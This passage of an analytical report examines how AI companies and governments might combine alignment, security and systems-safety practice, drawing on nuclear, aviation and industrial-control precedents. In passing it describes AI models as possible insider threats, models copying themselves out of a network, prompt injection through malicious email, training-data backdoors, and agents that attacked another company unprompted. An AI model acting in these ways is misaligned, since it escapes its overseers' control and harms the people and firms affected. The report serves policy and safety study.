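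Financial incentives explain some of the rise in output. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) compared reactors that moved into competitive electricity markets with those that did not, and linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10% increase in output. High output is also a doubtful measure of safety, because a plant can keep running by putting off inspections, as Davis-Besse did. In 2002, workers there found that acid from a leak had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years.

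Nuclear regulators have also made plants combine safety with security. After the attacks of September 2001, plants added barriers, locks and guards, some of which could slow down an operator trying to reach a valve. Since 2009, an NRC rule has required each plant to assess, before making a change for safety, whether it would weaken security, and vice versa. If the two conflict, the plant has to tell the people affected and offset the problem. There seems to be no published study of whether the rule has reduced conflicts or accidents.

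### Industrial control

Engineers who design control systems for factories and power grids have tried to analyse safety and security together. A lockout after three wrong passwords keeps intruders out, but it could also stop a panicking operator from shutting down a reactor vessel. Separate teams could miss this conflict, because the safety team might never learn of the lockout and the security team might not ask who needs to log in during an emergency.

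In 2015, Siwar Kriaa and colleagues surveyed methods for combining safety and security. The next year, Sabarathinam Chockalingam and colleagues identified seven that cover both in one risk assessment. In some, either the safety team or the security team finishes its analysis and passes the results to the other. In the rest, both teams work on the same model from the start. William Young and Nancy Leveson have extended STPA, a hazard analysis method, to security by treating an attack as one more reason why a controller might give an unsafe command.

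These papers mostly demonstrate a method on one or two examples, such as a car or a small power grid. No controlled comparison seems to show that a joint analysis finds more problems than two separate analyses that take the same total time. In the nearest experiment, which covered only safety, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA and two older methods to three systems, including train doors and anti-lock brakes. The methods differed significantly in how much they helped the students find, but results from students working on small examples are a poor guide to how experienced engineers would do at a refinery.

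A fair test would not be very expensive. A company could give the same plant design to several pairs of specialists, have some pairs work together and others work apart, allow everyone the same number of hours, and have outsiders judge which of the problems they found were serious. Until someone does this, the case for joint analysis rests on examples of conflicts like the password lockout, which show that it can help but not how often it is worth doing.

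### Conditions that recur

The programmes with better records share several features, but some that failed had them too, and no study has isolated the effect of any one feature.

In all of these sectors, people can interrupt the work and colleagues expect them to. A nurse can hold up an operation, a first officer can challenge a captain, and reactor operators have the authority and the duty to shut down a reactor if they think it is unsafe. AI companies have begun to give staff similar powers, as OpenAI did after July 2026, but the rules are new and each company can withdraw its own. People also have to practise using this authority. The veterans' hospitals trained whole teams and followed up with them for a year, and airline crews return to the simulator regularly.

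Incident reports also reach people outside the organisation. Nuclear plants share them through INPO's network, and NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots on behalf of the US aviation regulator since 1976. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. AI laboratories seem to have nothing equivalent for near misses. European and Californian laws require the largest developers to report serious incidents to officials, but those reports need not reach engineers at other companies. Anthropic discovered its own intrusions only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, which suggests routine sharing would be useful.

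Outside regulators enforce the arrangements in aviation and nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at each nuclear plant and can order a plant to shut down. No American regulator has comparable power over the training or testing of AI models.

Some writers think AI companies could manage without waiting for one. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that the largest firms are "hostages of one another", since one company's recklessness puts pressure on the rest, and that the nuclear industry's self-regulation is a model for them. The phrase recalls *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book on INPO, whose member utilities knew that another meltdown anywhere could close all their plants.

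The comparison with AI is limited because most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that lost little by showing one another how they ran their reactors, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. INPO also needed help from the regulator. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January, INPO sent the owner's board a severe report on the company's management, and the company's two top executives soon left. With no regulator able to halt a training run, an AI company could more easily ignore such reports from a similar institute.

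## Efforts to join the fields in AI, and their costs

Researchers, governments and companies have tried several ways of bringing the fields together, though AI companies have nothing like the nuclear utilities' institute. Most of these efforts date from 2025 or 2026, and much of what their organisers have published describes plans.

### Shared research priorities

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should study next. The result, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, includes "system safety assessment", which covers the people and procedures around a model as well as the model itself. It gives the example of a company whose staff discover worrying behaviour in its own system and might either escalate the problem quickly or play it down because they have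 other priorities. Testing the model alone cannot show which they would do.

The document cites aircraft and nuclear reactor control as precedents and acknowledges that organisational safety audits are "not common" in AI. But this part proposes no particular study and fills less than a page, compared with about three pages on testing AI systems. The glossary's definition of an AI system is essentially the one Dobbe had criticised for leaving out users. No contributor lists an affiliation with an aviation, nuclear or human factors organisation, though affiliations don't show what people trained in.

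The part on secure evaluation infrastructure is more concrete. Outside evaluators need to examine a model without being able to copy it, and the company should not see the test questions, because it could train the model to pass them. An alignment researcher can write such a test but needs a security engineer to build the environment it runs in. The *Singapore Consensus* treats suitable methods as already possible but says companies and evaluators have yet to use many of them.

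A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. They include least privilege, which comes from security engineering, and legibility and human oversight, which are human factors topics. This shows that experts from many countries can agree on a list that spans the fields, but there is no public sign yet that a funder or company has changed a decision because of it.

### Two institutes with new names

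On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying that the institute's work "won't change". But the announcement also introduces a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and states that the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls this a significant departure from the institute's 2023 remit, which had included social harms.

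Misalignment stayed within the institute's remit. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's spending is consistent with his letter. The UK AI Security Institute reported that by February 2026 its Alignment Project had chosen its first 60 research projects and raised £27 million in total.

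In September 2025 the institute also published a study with the National Cyber Security Centre on whether the way security researchers report software flaws would suit flaws in AI safeguards. A month later it published another, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, on planting backdoors through training data. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reports that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse. Adam Beaumont himself moved to the institute as interim director from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where he was chief AI officer.

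The new name probably did little to bring any of this about, because the institute was already testing models with security specialists before 2025. Its hiring has not obviously changed either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open call for people to work on controlling agents and investigating their misbehaviour, is for AI research scientists and engineers with hands-on AI research experience. The experience sought does not include forensic investigation, an established security speciality, though one advert is weak evidence. The research areas on the institute's *About* page include alignment, control and cyber misuse, but not how a company's staff respond when a safeguard fails.

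The American institute has had a harder time. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). A focus on "demonstrable" risks could have excluded alignment research on future models, but the centre kept Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

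CAISI's main problems have been money, turnover and authority. It received $10 million in each of three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British institute receives £66 million a year, six to eight times as much according to press reports. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

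Transformer compares the two institutes' effect on companies. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the US government blocked it, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institute's name, so that change can't explain the difference in results.

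### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Many of the goals require different departments to work together, and the company hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function". A manager who needs help from another department can point to a public deadline.

| Goal | Status on 19 October 2026 |
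|---|---|
| Harden many parts of the company's systems | Due July 2027, with data-centre and platform security added |
| Build prototypes of a highly secure workplace and of checks on model outputs | Broadly achieved, except for physical security |
| Find more substantial flaws than a public bug bounty does | Completed early |
| Investigate attacks automatically | Due January 2027 |
| Record and analyse all critical development work | Due January 2027 |
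| Keep models in line with the company's published constitution | Retired in its current form |
| Propose policies on embedded evaluators and the pace of AI development | Due December 2026 and January 2027 |

The plan to record all critical development work joins the fields most closely. AI systems would search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". A security team that works this way treats the model as a possible threat as well as something to protect from thieves.

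One of the finished prototypes, which checks that an output came from a particular model, could also serve both fields. Alignment researchers need this assurance too, as the spoofed transcripts at OpenAI showed. While building the prototype, Anthropic began attaching digital signatures to all the text its models exchange internally. So far the signatures have caught one harmless glitch.

The roadmap has led to at least one documented change of plan. In May, Anthropic postponed the secure-workplace prototype by four and a half months so that its staff could work on general hardening. It is harder to say whether publishing the goals caused any cooperation that would not have happened anyway. Anthropic believes that its earlier safety policy pushed it to act, but it had already reassigned engineers to security in April. In the same May update, it declined to set a new goal on data retention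 because other internal processes would advance that work.

Anthropic reports its own results, and it redacts parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers. In its most impressive result, an automated system matched or beat the best human attack on its biological-weapons filters in all 24 comparisons. Those comparisons used only eight questions, each tried on three versions of the filter. None of the remaining goals covers how well staff handle alerts, although reviewers' mistakes had kept flawed training environments in use that spring.

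### Recruiting from security

Several organisations now try to attract security professionals to work on AI risk. *AI security*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that people with both security skills and AI expertise are "relatively rare" even at the leading AI companies. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* lists possible employers for experienced security specialists. In Australia, Harriet Farlow's company Mileva Security Labs worked with two universities, with funding from Foresight, to study how often AI security incidents happen, according to Black Hat MEA's *Harriet Farlow*.

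Conferences try to give the two groups a common problem. At the Paris AI Security Forum 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a talk called "AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care", in which he compared an advanced AI system to an insider threat. Security engineers already know how to limit what a dishonest employee can do, and they could apply much of that knowledge to a model without first deciding whether it has intentions.

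The guides show that there is demand, and people met at the conference, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many people changed jobs because of these efforts. All of the efforts recruit from security, so they do little for systems safety and human factors, where the gap is probably wider.

### A narrower idea of security

On the day the British institute changed its name, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". People who study attacks on models have a related worry, because many governments and funders increasingly use "AI security" to mean stopping foreign states from stealing the most capable models. Even perfect protection against theft would not stop an attacker from hijacking a company's AI assistant with a malicious email.

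The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a project in which companies, national security leaders, data-centre operators and chip suppliers are drawing up a roadmap to "Security Level 5", a standard of protection against the most capable states. The project, so far documented only as a plan, also aims to prevent loss of control, and some of the same measures would help. A network that makes it hard for a spy to copy a model out also makes it hard for the model to copy itself out. The overlap is only partial, because such a network would neither reveal whether a model is trying to copy itself out nor stop a prompt injection.

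Closer ties with security agencies can also bring more secrecy, but systems safety engineers rely on published reports to learn from accidents at other companies. In June 2026, CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models. The government has not explained why, and politics may have mattered more than security.

### Borrowed terms

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its discipline. They call this "safety revisionism" and are most concerned about military systems.

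They start from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr held that engineers should estimate risks, while a democratic society decides how much risk to accept. Only then can anyone say how good a safeguard has to be:

$$\text{risk reduction factor}=\frac{\text{how often the harm would occur without the safeguard}}{\text{how often society will tolerate it}} .$$

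Suppose an agent would issue a disastrous command 36 times a year without a safeguard, and that society tolerates one such command in ten years. The safeguard must reduce the risk by a factor of $36/0.1=360$, so it may miss at most about 0.3% of these commands. Safety engineers sort such requirements into four integrity levels, and even the lowest requires a factor of at least ten. In Anthropic's test with hired coders, its classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, which corresponds to a factor of about nine. Anthropic never claimed that the classifier met such a standard, and other safeguards would reduce the risk further. But nobody can judge whether a factor of nine is enough without first setting a tolerable rate, such as one disastrous command in ten years.

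No legislature has set such a figure for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies have set their own thresholds instead. They cite a Google DeepMind framework that describes setting a target "based on a safety case". In older industries the target comes first, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. A company that sets its target while writing the safety case can choose one that it already meets. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In security it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds, but AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful answers.

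A defence official who hears familiar safety terms may assume that a system has passed the checks those terms usually imply. The US defence department's Task Force Lima, which was to work out how to evaluate large AI models for military use, assessed their general capabilities instead of building on existing safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this to certifying a "generic" vehicle without asking whether it is an aircraft.

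The paper makes a good case that the terms have changed meaning. It is harder to show that the new meanings displaced military standards, because officials in a hurry to adopt AI might have skipped the standards whatever the companies called their tests. Part of the paper is also out of date. In April 2025 it treated the idea that models might act autonomously and cause harm as speculation outside the scope of safety engineering. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company unprompted, which engineers would class as a hazard.

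Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, made a similar point about Britain. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would let AI systems into defence too early, and she wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced a partnership with Anthropic. But the institute can test models before release largely because companies give it access, and it has published flaws in their products.

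These are objections to joining the fields in name only. AI Now wants developers to adopt the older standards in full, which would require them to work much more closely with safety engineers.

### Alignment work and scarce experts

Alignment researchers have their own reason for caution, which is that money and staff may drift towards security, where problems are easier to explain to a minister or a board and fixes are easier to show. Anthropic's roadmap is ambiguous evidence of such a shift. The company retired its only alignment goal in October while adding two for security, but it says it dropped one part of the alignment goal because a routine check of its training data had found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching. It continues to assess models for alignment and says it will publish more about its goals. Together with the British grants, this suggests that security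 crowding out alignment is a risk to watch for, but that it has not clearly happened.

Staff shortages are easier to document. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. Systems safety engineers would also be scarce if AI companies wanted many of them. If the two engineers in Google's five-month STPA pilot spent half their time on it, analysing 20 similar services a year would take more than eight full-time engineers.

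Hiring specialists from these fields also takes them away from other work. A careers mentor argues in *We need non-cybersecurity people too* that an oversupply of cybersecurity specialists would not be ideal, and that people who run technology and infrastructure can reduce AI risk without retraining. If AI systems attack hospitals or power grids, the engineers who stayed in those sectors will be useful. AI companies could instead teach hazard analysis to some of their current staff and hire a few experienced people to check the work, though a short course does not replace years of control-room experience.

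### Working together without merging

Qi and colleagues want risk managers to consider accidents and attacks together, but they define safety and security separately. This partly addresses the worry that one field will absorb another, because a team can assess a system for both while treating them as distinct questions.

A full merger would also remove a check, because one team with one manager and one set of assumptions is more likely to miss a problem than two teams that review a test separately. But two teams that never talk can miss a problem they could find only by combining their knowledge.

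A company could get some of both benefits by having the teams write down their findings separately, then meet to analyse whatever neither could settle alone. This requires an extra meeting, some duplicated work, and somebody with the authority to delay the test if the teams still disagree.
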